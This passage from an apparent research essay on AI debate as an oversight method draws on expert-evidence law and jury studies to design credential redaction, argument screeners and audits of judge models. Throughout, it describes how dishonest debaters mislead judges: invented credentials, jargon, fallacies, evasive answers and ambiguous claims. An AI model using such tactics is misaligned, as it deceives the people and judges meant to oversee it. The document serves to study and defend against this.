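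Neutral rewriting is unlikely to hide which of two different models wrote an argument. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. After another model had rephrased or translated the texts, it was still right more than 90% of the time, and it did well above chance even on summaries.

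Copies of one model should be easier to disguise. When Sun and colleagues used the classifier to distinguish two methods of sampling text from the same model, it was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a debater that writes as a physician may differ from its copy in more than the sampling method, so the auditor still has to test whether the credential itself can be detected.

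The auditor takes finished debates and adds a title and an expert style to a randomly chosen side, without changing its claims. After redacting the debates, the auditor trains the classifier on some questions and tests it on others, so that it can't score well by memorising a topic. Guessing would score 50% on average, and the margin of error with 400 test debates is about 5 points, so a score of 52% is compatible with no leak, while 58% is good evidence of one.

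A low score means little if the classifier is weak, so the auditor should first confirm that the classifier can find the label in the unredacted text, where it ought to be right nearly every time. The classifier also needs enough training data. The one used by Sun and colleagues kept improving until it had about 10,000 samples.

A second version of the test tells one debater from the start that it is a physician. This is closer to real use, but a classifier score above chance is harder to interpret, because the instruction may also have changed the debater's arguments. The debater may say more about dosage, for example, and the judge should see such differences. The auditor should also repeat the swap test on the redacted debates to check whether the verdict still shifts, because a classifier may detect traces that don't affect the judge.

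Text rewritten to sound neutral can also suggest a particular kind of author. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compared what classifiers inferred about writers before and after a language model rewrote their texts. After the rewrite, the classifiers more often placed the writers in older age groups and predicted that they had stronger moral concerns. If a rewriter makes both sides of a debate sound equally authoritative, neither gains an advantage. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one side, so the same rewriter could make the judge trust every answer too much.

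### Errors that rewriting introduces

A rewriter can change what a debater argued. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of how language models rewrite arguments, warns that the models' tendency towards a positive tone could turn an argument against something into one in favour of it. Smaller changes are harder to spot. If "makes serious bleeding more likely" becomes "may cause bleeding", the honest side in the warfarin debate loses much of its case. The comparison in step 4 therefore has to cover the strength of each claim as well as its subject. Debaters could also flag errors in the rewritten version of their own argument, as long as the judge doesn't see those complaints.

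Making two texts sound alike can also strengthen a judge's bias toward its own answer. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied judge models that compared their own answers about long stories and articles with another model's. When they replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge became less likely to recognise the answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. They then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both were in the judge's style. The bias grew, although they had expected it to shrink further.

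Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A debate judge might likewise rely more on its initial opinion after neutral rewriting, which would defeat the purpose of the debate when that opinion is wrong. An auditor can check for this by recording the judge's answer before the debate, then comparing how often the original and rewritten versions change it from wrong to right. Using a separate model as the rewriter also seems wise, so that neither argument ends up in the judge's own style.

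Some apparent self-preference may arise because a judge that gets a question wrong may favour the wrong answer whoever wrote it. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) rechecked such measurements, Qwen2.5 32B's self-preference score on a set of maths problems fell from 46.6% to 8.3%. The concern about initial opinions remains either way, because it doesn't depend on the judge recognising its own work.

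A designer who distrusts rewriting could warn the judge instead. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time without a warning and 90.6% of the time when warned about this bias. But only the wrong answers had these cues, so a judge could have improved just by distrusting anything scholarly. To find out whether a warning helps the judge tell good evidence from bad, an auditor would have to add the same cues to right answers too.

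### When a credential is worth keeping

Hiding credentials loses useful evidence mainly when debaters choose their own answers and the protocol has verified the credentials. In the earlier example, a verified credential held by only one side had a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and a judge reading a redacted debate can't use that evidence.

The protocol can keep this evidence without showing it to the judge. The judge reads the redacted debate and states a probability. The protocol then multiplies the judge's odds by the credential's measured likelihood ratio, so the credential counts for as much as its record supports, however impressive it sounds. If the judge gives the side with the credential a 60% chance, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and a ratio of 3.5 raises them to 5.25 to 1, or 84%.

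The ratio has to measure only what the credential adds to the arguments, or the protocol will count the same expertise twice. The designer should estimate the ratio from past debates in which the judge gave similar probabilities after reading redacted text. If the side with the credential won no more of those debates on the merits than the judge's probabilities implied, the ratio is 1 and the credential can stay hidden.

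## Screening arguments before the judge hears them

Redaction hides who is speaking but still lets bad arguments reach the judge. A designer can also screen out unreliable arguments before the judge hears them, as the mediator in O'Keefe's proposal would. American trial judges already screen expert testimony for reliability. Over a century, their tests have shifted from reputation to the steps that led an expert to a conclusion, which suits a screener that should ignore credentials. The evidence on how well trial judges apply these tests is less encouraging.

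### From general acceptance to Rule 702

In Frye v. United States, a murder case from 1923, the court refused to admit a lie detector test that the defence offered as evidence of innocence. Under the Frye test, which grew out of that decision, a scientific method is admissible only if specialists in the field generally accept it. The trial judge only has to find out what those specialists think of the method, and doesn't have to understand it. The weakness of this test is that the specialists may all accept a technique nobody has tested.

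The Supreme Court dropped this test for federal courts in 1993, in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals. The plaintiffs blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. As Berger (2011) explains in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, the decision made the trial judge a gatekeeper who must check that expert testimony is both relevant and reliable. Relevance includes "fit", a real connection between the expert's theory and the facts in dispute. In an earlier case, a court had rejected an expert on eyewitness error because the case involved none of the problems he discussed, such as the difficulty of identifying someone of another race.

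Reliability in this context means what scientists call validity. The judge can consider several factors:

- whether the theory or technique is testable, and whether anyone has tested it
- whether it has passed peer review or appeared in print
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether specialists generally accept it

The Court did not intend the factors as a checklist. None of them concerns the witness's degrees or titles, although Rule 702 separately requires an expert to have suitable knowledge, training or experience.

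General Electric v. Joiner (1997) allowed judges to check an expert's conclusion as well as the method. The plaintiff, a 37-year-old long-time smoker, argued that PCBs, the chemicals in the mock trial described earlier, had promoted his lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed a different type of cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude these experts. A judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"), and may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". Credentials tend to make this kind of gap easier to overlook, since a listener may accept an unexplained conclusion because a physician reached it.

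Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) applied the gatekeeper's duty to every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience. A tyre analyst had concluded from a visual inspection that a defect caused a fatal blowout, and the Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. Experts can still draw on experience, but they must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work.

Since 2000, Rule 702 has required that expert testimony help the fact-finder, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Many courts nevertheless left these questions for the jury to weigh. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives this as part of the reason for a 2023 amendment that added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule. The amendment also changed the wording of the last requirement,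 from the expert having applied the methods reliably to the expert's *opinion* reflecting a reliable application.

### Proposed Rule 707 on evidence from AI

A debater's argument is AI output that resembles expert opinion but comes with no human expert. Federal rulemakers have spent more than three years considering evidence of this kind.

When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, courts can examine the tool along with the expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, considered two examples before its May 2026 meeting. In one, a federal court excluded a damages expert who could not explain how a software tool had scored the importance of patents. In the other, an expert in a New York trust dispute had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall his prompt. The court entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly and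 got a different value each time.

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when someone without expertise reports what an AI produced. No evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, an example the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives in his abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

In August 2025, the committee published proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same evidence would have had to meet them when it came from a witness. It would also have exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

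The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposal because AI output often does the work of expert testimony. Other groups objected, for different reasons:

- The American Association for Justice, in a comment from AAJ (2026), doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently. It pointed out that the committee's own example of a simple instrument, a mercury thermometer, doesn't generate evidence by machine at all.
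- The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports.
- The Washington Legal Foundation argued in WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony.
- Testimony for a January hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), described a search of the case law that found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert.

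Reported cases are an incomplete record of what happens at trial, so the last objection is weaker than it seems. Furman notes that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association believe the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

On May 7, 2026, the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. Under the new draft, the side offering the evidence would have to give notice and ordinarily have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. The committee then decided not to advance the draft and to consult technical experts in the autumn, partly to find out whether any rule was needed. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* gives December 2029 as the earliest possible effective date.

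The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston, with a symposium on the AI rules that month (Govly, 2026). In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the group LCJ asked that the symposium consider whether lawyers can properly test admitted AI evidence when there is no expert to cross-examine. The rule's prospects now look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing the prominent project" amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

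Designers can still learn from the note accompanying the revised draft, which says that courts should usually exclude the output of a process nobody can explain, but that validation studies showing a low error rate can make up for the missing explanation. It also tells courts to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether its output is reproducible. An auditor can run all of these checks on a debater.

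A debater's error rate is less informative than a facial recognition program's, however, because a debater who is assigned the wrong answer still has to defend it. A screener therefore has to examine each argument, no matter how good the debater's record is.

### How well trial judges screen

*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), by Kovera and McAuliff, tested judges on descriptions of an expert's psychological research. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about one with no control group, a confound, or an experimenter who might have biased the results. Researchers tested the same flaws on jurors in the child abuse trial. Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence. Neither the study's validity nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which is one of the Daubert factors, made a difference.

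Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded study lower, but they were no better at spotting the missing control group or the potential bias.

A screener that passed 17% of sound arguments and 17% of flawed ones would remove most of the flawed arguments from a debate, but also most of the sound ones. Passing would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would give the judge no information about whether an argument was sound.

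*Judicial gatekeeping and the social construction of the admissibility of expert testimony* (Merlino, Murray and Richardson, 2008) analysed 192 federal district court cases involving toxicology, psychology or psychiatry, and financial damages. As time passed after Daubert, trial judges evaluated more characteristics of the experts but no more characteristics of the evidence. The legal tests call for nearly the opposite. Judges examined the most features of the evidence in toxicology cases and when the evidence was quantitative, perhaps because a non-specialist can check more when there are numbers.

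The expert's discipline also seems to matter. In a sample of 575 federal district court rulings on challenged experts, judges were more likely to admit evidence from natural scientists and medical experts than from social scientists, even after adjustment for other differences among the experts, judges and cases. The natural scientists and medical experts may have offered sounder evidence, but the same pattern would appear if judges used a discipline's prestige as a shortcut. There is no independent record of which evidence was sound.

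### Checking the method or its application

Peruzzi and Cevolani (2024), in *The gatekeeper's dilemma*, separate two things a trial judge can check: whether an expert's method is reliable in general, and whether the expert applied it correctly in this case. Few experts fail the first check, because litigants usually hire reputable people who use accepted methods. A judge who stops there lets misapplied methods through, but there may be no agreed rules for checking the application, particularly in fields such as economics.

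They illustrate the choice with two cases. In Concord Boat v. Brunswick, boat builders accused Brunswick, an engine maker, of anticompetitive conduct. Their economist used a textbook model of competition between two firms to argue that Brunswick would have held half the market without that conduct. Brunswick already had about 75% before the conduct began, and the appeals court excluded the testimony because the model did not fit the market. In a case against American Express, the government objected that the company's economist had used unsuitable variables in a regression. The trial judge admitted it anyway, because regression is an established method and this one had no overt flaw.

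Peruzzi and Cevolani discuss Rule 702 as it stood before the 2023 amendment. The amendment makes it harder for a judge to stop after the first check, since the side offering the expert must now show that the expert more likely than not applied the method reliably. It doesn't supply the missing rules for deciding what counts as a reliable application.

The dilemma is worse in AI debate. A screener that could reliably tell whether every argument applied to the case could settle the debate without a judge. A more limited screener can exclude an argument when only the debater's word links the evidence to the conclusion, and leave disputed links for the opponent to attack.

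### The gatekeeper effect

Screening also affects how people treat the evidence that gets through. *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* describes two experiments that Schweitzer and Michael Saks ran with university students as mock jurors. The students' reliance on scientific evidence depended strongly on whether they thought a judge had deemed it acceptable. Schweitzer and Saks conclude that judges who admit expert testimony "are implicitly lending credence to the testimony, increasing its persuasiveness".

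The gatekeeper effect is jurors' tendency to trust evidence more because they assume a judge has reviewed it. Not every American court follows Daubert, so some jurors may trust evidence because of a review that never took place. Even when a judge has reviewed the evidence, the extra trust could be excessive. If trial judges screen as poorly as those in the Kovera and McAuliff experiment, jurors can learn almost nothing about the quality of evidence from its admission.

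A judge model might make the same assumption, particularly if its instructions mention a screening stage. The database migration example points to a related risk. In that single case, a false finding from an earlier screening seems to have outweighed the judge's own inspection, although the finding counted against the work rather than in its favour.

An auditor can measure the gatekeeper effect by giving a judge the same debates under three sets of instructions. One set doesn't mention screening, another states that a screener approved every argument, and the third states that no one screened them. The arguments are identical, so any consistent difference in verdicts or stated confidence comes from what the judge was told about screening. Half the debates should contain an argument known to be flawed, so that the auditor can tell whether the claim of screening makes the judge trust every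 argument more or only the sound ones.

### Building a screener for debate

The screener should read the redacted argument, the question under debate and any source the argument cites, with tools to open those sources. It should not see the debaters' names, titles or records, or any indication of which way the judge is leaning. It should screen each argument separately, so that one bad argument doesn't remove a whole speech.

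The table applies four questions from the legal tests to two arguments that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. Redaction could leave both arguments in place.

| Question | Legal source | "Leading cardiologists consider this safe" | "The drugs barely change each other's levels in the blood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument bear on the dispute? | Daubert's "fit" | Yes | Yes, on one way the drugs could interact |
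| Can someone check the facts behind it? | Rule 702, sufficient facts or data | No, it names no cardiologist or source | Yes, in a pharmacology reference |
| Does this kind of reasoning usually work? | Daubert's reliability factors | Only if the consensus is real | Yes, for questions about blood levels |
| Does something other than the debater's word link the facts to the conclusion? | Joiner's "analytical gap" | No | Partly, because changed blood levels are one cause of bleeding |
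| Ruling | | Exclude unless the debater adds a source | Admit |

The second argument is still misleading because it leaves out the other ways ibuprofen can cause bleeding. The screener admits it because its claims are true and relevant, and the opponent can point out the omission. A screener that excluded it for supporting the wrong answer would be deciding the debate.

Screening arguments one at a time can also exclude a good cumulative case. The plaintiff in Joiner argued that several studies together showed a link between PCBs and cancer, even if none was enough alone. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, noted that risk assessors often reason this way. Suppose a debater has four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One piece raises a judge's confidence from 50% to 60%, which may look too weak to admit. All four together have a ratio of about 5 and raise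 it to 84%. The screener should therefore ask whether an argument adds any evidence, and should never exclude one just because it does not prove the answer.

#### Setting the threshold

Suppose the screener estimates the probability *p* that an argument is reliable. Let *A* be the harm from admitting an unreliable argument and *E* the harm from excluding a reliable one. Admitting the argument has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and excluding it has an expected cost of *pE*. The screener should admit the argument when

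*p* > *A* / (*A* + *E*)

If admitting an unreliable argument is as harmful as excluding a reliable one, the threshold for admission is a 50% chance that the argument is reliable, which matches the courts' "more likely than not" standard. In a debate, the opponent can expose an unreliable argument, so admitting one probably does less harm than excluding a reliable one. If excluding a reliable argument is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25%. In a consultancy, nobody answers the consultant. If admitting an unreliable argument is three times as harmful there as excluding a reliable one, the threshold rises to 75%.

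The debater should carry the burden of proof, as the side offering an expert does in court. The debater has the evidence or knows where to find it, and the screener shouldn't have to search the literature for support that the debater didn't provide.

#### Appeals

Courts make wrongful exclusions hard to undo. Under Joiner, appeals courts defer to a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert, and review it only for "abuse of discretion". Berger adds that plaintiffs whose only expert on a crucial issue is excluded often lose before reaching a jury. In Weisgram v. Marley, a jury found for the plaintiffs, but an appeals court ruled that their experts should not have been allowed to testify. The Supreme Court refused the plaintiffs a new trial with better experts because they had known the standard from the start.

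One reason for such finality is that trials are expensive. Repeating a model's review costs far less, so the screener can tell the debater which of the four questions its argument failed, and the debater can then add a source, narrow the claim or appeal. A second screener should decide the appeal without seeing the first ruling, because it may otherwise defer to that ruling. One revision and one appeal per argument seem a sensible limit, since a debater with unlimited attempts could keep rewording a bad argument until a screener happened to let it through.

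#### What the judge learns about screening

The judge should receive the admitted arguments with no mark of approval. The protocol also has to renumber them and delete any reply to an excluded argument. Otherwise the judge will be able to tell that something is missing, and a judge that knows arguments were screened out may infer that the rest are sound.

A designer who doesn't want to conceal the screening could state its limits instead. The committee note to the revised Rule 707 suggests that trial judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Similarly, the designer could tell a judge model that screening removes only some bad arguments and that any argument it reads may be wrong. An auditor can test this warning by adding it as a fourth set of instructions in the experiment on the gatekeeper effect.

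### When screening reduces errors

Whether a screener helps depends on how many bad arguments it catches and how much the judge trusts the rest. Suppose 30 of every 100 arguments are unreliable, and a judge with no screener accepts 40% of those. It makes 12 errors. Now suppose the designer adds a screener, and the judge accepts 60% of the unreliable arguments that pass because it assumes that someone has vetted them. If the screener catches a fraction *c* of the bad arguments, the number of errors is

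30 × (1 − *c*) × 0.6 = 18 × (1 − *c*)

This is below 12 only when *c* is more than one third. The figures are illustrative. The table also shows what happens if the judge's trust doesn't change.

| Unreliable arguments caught, out of 30 | Errors if the judge trusts what passed (60%) | Errors if its trust doesn't change (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 9 | 6 |
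| 20 | 6 | 4 |

A screener that catches 5 of the 30 helps if the judge doesn't know about it but makes matters worse if the judge does, which is the main reason not to tell the judge.

To be useful in this example, a screener must catch more than a third of the unreliable arguments, but that isn't enough if it also excludes too many reliable ones. A screener that excluded 83% of all arguments, as the judges in the Kovera and McAuliff experiment did, would catch about 25 of the 30 unreliable arguments but also throw out 58 of the 70 reliable ones. Much smaller losses can cancel the benefit. If the judge's trust doesn't change, catching 10 bad arguments prevents 4 errors. But if the screener also excludes 7 good arguments, of which the judge would have accepted 70%, the judge misses about 5 arguments it would have been right to accept.

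Some extra trust is reasonable when a screener is good. If a screener admits 90% of reliable arguments and 50% of unreliable ones, passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a judge that was 40% confident in an argument should become about 55% confident. Rising to 60% would require a ratio of 2.25, which would be right only if the screener admitted 40% of unreliable arguments and still admitted 90% of reliable ones. Hiding the screening from the judge gives up this information, but that is probably worth it until an auditor has shown that the judge can use the screener's record without overreacting.

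The calculation also assumes that the screener catches bad arguments at random, but it will catch the obvious ones first, and the judge may have rejected those anyway. Without screening, the judge in the example rejects 18 of the 30 unreliable arguments. If the screener's 10 catches all come from those 18, the 12 arguments that fool the judge still reach it, and screening prevents no errors. The useful measure is therefore the screener's catch rate on arguments that would have fooled the judge.

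### Checking the screener

A screener that defers to credentials would move the original problem to an earlier stage, where it is harder to see. The judge never reads the excluded arguments, so it can't notice when the screener has rejected a sound one because it seemed amateurish. The trial judges in the study by Merlino and colleagues had a legal test aimed at methods but still gave increasing attention to the experts, so instructing a model to ignore credentials is unlikely to be enough.

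The swap test works on screeners if the auditor records how often the screener admits an argument instead of which side wins. Suppose it admits 60% of a set of arguments written in an expert style and 45% of the same arguments in plain language. If the two versions make the same claims, the 15-point difference is undue deference. Redaction should remove most titles before this stage, so the auditor should focus on cues likely to survive it, such as cited authorities and traces of an expert style. Given the pattern in the 575 court rulings, the auditor should also test whether equally strong arguments from physics and sociology pass equally often.

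To measure the screener's accuracy, the auditor can plant arguments whose quality is known. Sound ones can come from solved problems with verified steps, and flawed ones from the same problems with a single error introduced. The test needs to be reasonably large. If the screener catches 15 of 30 planted flaws, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%, which includes the example's break-even rate of one third. If it catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The auditor should also give the flawed arguments to the judge without screening, to learn which ones would have fooled it.

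Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a skilled debater would choose, so people should also review a random sample of real rulings, including exclusions that no debater appealed. Reviewers should see the argument and its sources but not the screener's decision, just as the second screener should not see the first one's ruling.

The screener should also be a different model from the judge, preferably from another developer. If both are the same model, arguments that deceive one will tend to deceive the other. The screener would then mostly remove arguments the judge could have rejected alone, and approve those most likely to mislead the judge.

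## Cross-examination and opposing experts

Courts and AI debate both rely on opponents to expose misleading arguments that get past screening. In Daubert, the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening expert testimony. It expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the harm from any bad science they let through. In several experiments, however, an opposing expert made mock jurors doubt both experts without helping them tell good research from bad. AI debate allows a stricter form of cross-examination, in which the opponent questions separate copies of a debater. This can expose an invented qualification, unless every copy invents the same one.

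### Sensitisation and scepticism

A safeguard sensitises fact-finders if it helps them tell good evidence from bad, and produces scepticism if it only makes them believe all evidence less. The table uses illustrative rates to show the difference for a fact-finder who sees equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments.

| Safeguard | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Correct decisions |
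|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| One that produces scepticism | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| One that sensitises | 80% | 30% | 75% |

Scepticism about expert testimony prevents some errors but causes just as many others. An experiment that uses only flawed evidence can't show whether an opposing expert helps people recognise flaws or makes them doubt expert evidence in general, because both would reduce belief in the flawed evidence. In one mock sexual assault trial, 155 participants heard invalid testimony about hair comparison. A defence expert who explained its limits increased the number of not-guilty verdicts, but the same expert might have had the same effect on valid testimony.

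A judge has to pick one side in a debate, so it can't reject both when it gives their arguments equally little weight. It will probably give the answer it would have given without the debate.

### What opposing experts do to jurors

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews research, much of it her own, on how courts handle expert evidence. She reports that opposing experts led jurors to question whether other scientists accepted the first expert's research, and that the jurors then doubted what both experts said.

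In one of these experiments, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert. It made no difference whether that expert criticised the methods or whether the research was flawed.

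The researchers also tried to vary the defence expert's credibility. Students in a pilot test noticed the difference, but the community members who served as jurors in the main experiment did not. The experiment therefore can't show whether an opposing expert cancels the effect of a strong credential.

*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three more studies of why the safeguard failed, including one on how experts present their credentials. A traditional opposing expert again produced only scepticism. Levett's attempts to improve the safeguard showed some potential but needed more testing.

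According to the Association for Psychological Science review, an opposing expert did sensitise jurors when a visual demonstration took them through a study's flaws and showed how those flaws undermined its conclusions. This fits the child abuse trial described earlier, where jurors could recall the details that made a study flawed but apparently didn't see why those details mattered.

### The eyewitness experiments

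Earlier experiments on eyewitness testimony were more encouraging. *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes a series in which students watched a videotaped robbery trial that depended on one eyewitness. In some versions, the witness had identified the robber under good conditions. In others, the robber wore a disguise and showed a weapon, two weeks passed before the lineup, and the police gave suggestive instructions. The witness was either 80% or 100% confident, though confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

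In the first of these experiments, with 538 students, a psychologist for the defence explained how memory works. The prosecutor then cross-examined him, bringing out that he was paid about $60 an hour and had testified only for the defence. Without an expert, verdicts differed by only 0.20 standard deviations between good and poor witnessing conditions. When the expert described the research in words, the difference rose to 0.94. Hostile questioning about his fee and record evidently didn't prevent him from educating the jurors.

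However, adding percentages from experiments to the expert's testimony reduced the difference to 0.08. Jurors who heard only the verbal description also overcorrected, convicting somewhat less often when the eyewitness was more confident.

A second experiment, with 290 students, added a prosecution expert who attacked the research. Opposing experts did the most to make jurors sensitive to the witnessing conditions and sceptical of the eyewitness, and only they increased sensitivity by a statistically significant amount. The eyewitness's average credibility rating fell from 6.2 with no expert to 5.2 with opposing experts, and convictions fell from 57% to 42%. A court-appointed expert increased only scepticism.

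Penrod and Cutler suggest that jurors took the eyewitness evidence more seriously because both sides had gone to the trouble of hiring experts. The contest was also uneven, because the prosecution's expert conceded under cross-examination that the research met scientific standards and that most experimental psychologists disagreed with him.

The robbery trial may differ from the later experiments mainly in what jurors had to evaluate. Its experts helped jurors assess a third person's evidence, while jurors in the later trials had to decide whether one expert's criticism of another's research was right. A debater will probably help the judge more by explaining how to assess a piece of evidence than by attacking the opponent's reliability. In the warfarin debate, the honest side could explain why a normal clotting test doesn't rule out bleeding, and the judge could apply that explanation to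 the evidence without deciding which debater knows more.

### Cross-examination by lawyers

Cross-examination has helped jurors recognise some flaws in expert evidence but not others. The Association for Psychological Science review reports that scientifically informed questioning helped them see the problem when a study lacked a control group. It did not help when a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure, or when an expert relied on an unreliable psychological test. A missing control group was also the only flaw that jurors in the child abuse trial penalised without help. Cross-examination may therefore be better at reinforcing what jurors already understand than at teaching them something new.

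Questions about experts can also lower their credibility. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) gave jurors at a county courthouse a case built on a forensic dentist's testimony. The jurors found him less credible after he was cross-examined about his subjective judgement and his exposure to potentially biasing information. As with the hair evidence, this is an improvement only if jurors would otherwise have given the expert too much credibility.

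Lawyers also have to find a flaw before they can ask about it. In another study in the review, researchers gave lawyers descriptions of sound and flawed research. 95% of the lawyers said they would try to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the research made no difference. Their planned questions rarely addressed the research's real weaknesses, and they challenged the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

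An AI debater may do better, because a copy of the same model knows whatever its opponent knows about pharmacology. But it still has to make the judge understand why the flaw matters, and the judge may know less than either debater.

### Rhetoric that survived rebuttal

Liu and colleagues' study of detective debates offers more direct evidence on AI debate, because the judges read both sides and a rebuttal from each. The debates were about four mysteries, such as the theft of a diamond necklace, whose solutions were known. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each recounted the facts, made an argument and then rebutted the other's. The judges read the debate but not the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

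In each manipulated debate, one side used one of four styles. The table uses the halved measure described earlier, so the full verdict shifts are twice the figures shown.

| Style | What the manipulated side did | Effect in points (95% interval) | Judges who identified the manipulated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early piece of evidence as the reference point | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | 32% |
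| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | 24% |
| Jargon | Recast ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical terms | 7.2 (about −4 to 18) | 28% |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason with supporting facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | 35% |
| All four | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) | 30% |

Only the pooled effect is statistically significant (p = 0.002). The estimate for jargon is close to the average but comes from only 75 people, so its lack of significance doesn't mean that jargon had no effect. An experiment would need about 180 people for each placement of the jargon, or 360 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The verbosity result is hard to call a bias, because the longer version contained more evidence and a judge could reasonably give it more weight.

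Readers rarely recognized that jargon was being used to sway them. After their verdicts, 49% of those who had read a jargon-heavy debate reported noticing some biased style of argument, the same share as among those who had read a plain one. Only 6 of the 75 readers of jargon-heavy debates correctly named jargon as the manipulation.

Across all four styles, the 30% of judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but the questions came after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the manipulated side were no more accurate than the others, at 52% against 51%. Half the manipulated arguments supported the right answer, so believing them less would not by itself improve accuracy. Familiarity with the particular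 style didn't protect judges.

The plain debates did little to help the judges. By the reported figures, about 51% of judges reached the right verdict in them, no better than guessing. The two-route theory predicts that style will matter most where arguments give people little help, so judges might be less swayed by style in a more informative debate.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order never varied within a story, and that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke second may simply have been harder.

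The results are also harder to generalise because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. Most of the 16 jargon versions changed one or two of the six verdicts. One, about a stolen school trophy, changed five, so that all six judges accused an innocent man. The debates show that jargon can sway AI judges, but because of this selection they can't show how often it does.

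The study also didn't test the most obvious defence, which is for the opponent to point out the jargon. The unmanipulated side's words stayed the same, so no rebuttal did this. The results show that an ordinary rebuttal of the argument didn't cancel the effect of its style, but an opponent who objected to the style might have done better.

An auditor can test whether a rebuttal cancels the effect of a debater's false claim to be a physician by adding one sentence to the opponent's reply: "We are copies of the same model, and neither of us is a physician." Suppose the claim shifts verdicts by 18 points when it goes unanswered. If the added sentence reduces the shift to zero, the rebuttal is enough. If the shift becomes negative, the judge is penalising the debater for the title instead of ignoring it. The auditor should also try false accusations against debaters whose credentials the protocol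 has verified, because a judge that accepts those too has only become more sceptical of credentials in general.

### Questioning separate copies of a debater

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in 2019 that tried to make debate work, using people who argued about physics puzzles. In their early free-form debates, the dishonest debater often avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer.

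Ambiguity was a particular problem. A dishonest debater claims *X*, then argues that *X* implies the wrong answer, *Y*. But *X* has two meanings:

- *X*₁ is true but doesn't imply *Y*.
- *X*₂ implies *Y* but is false.

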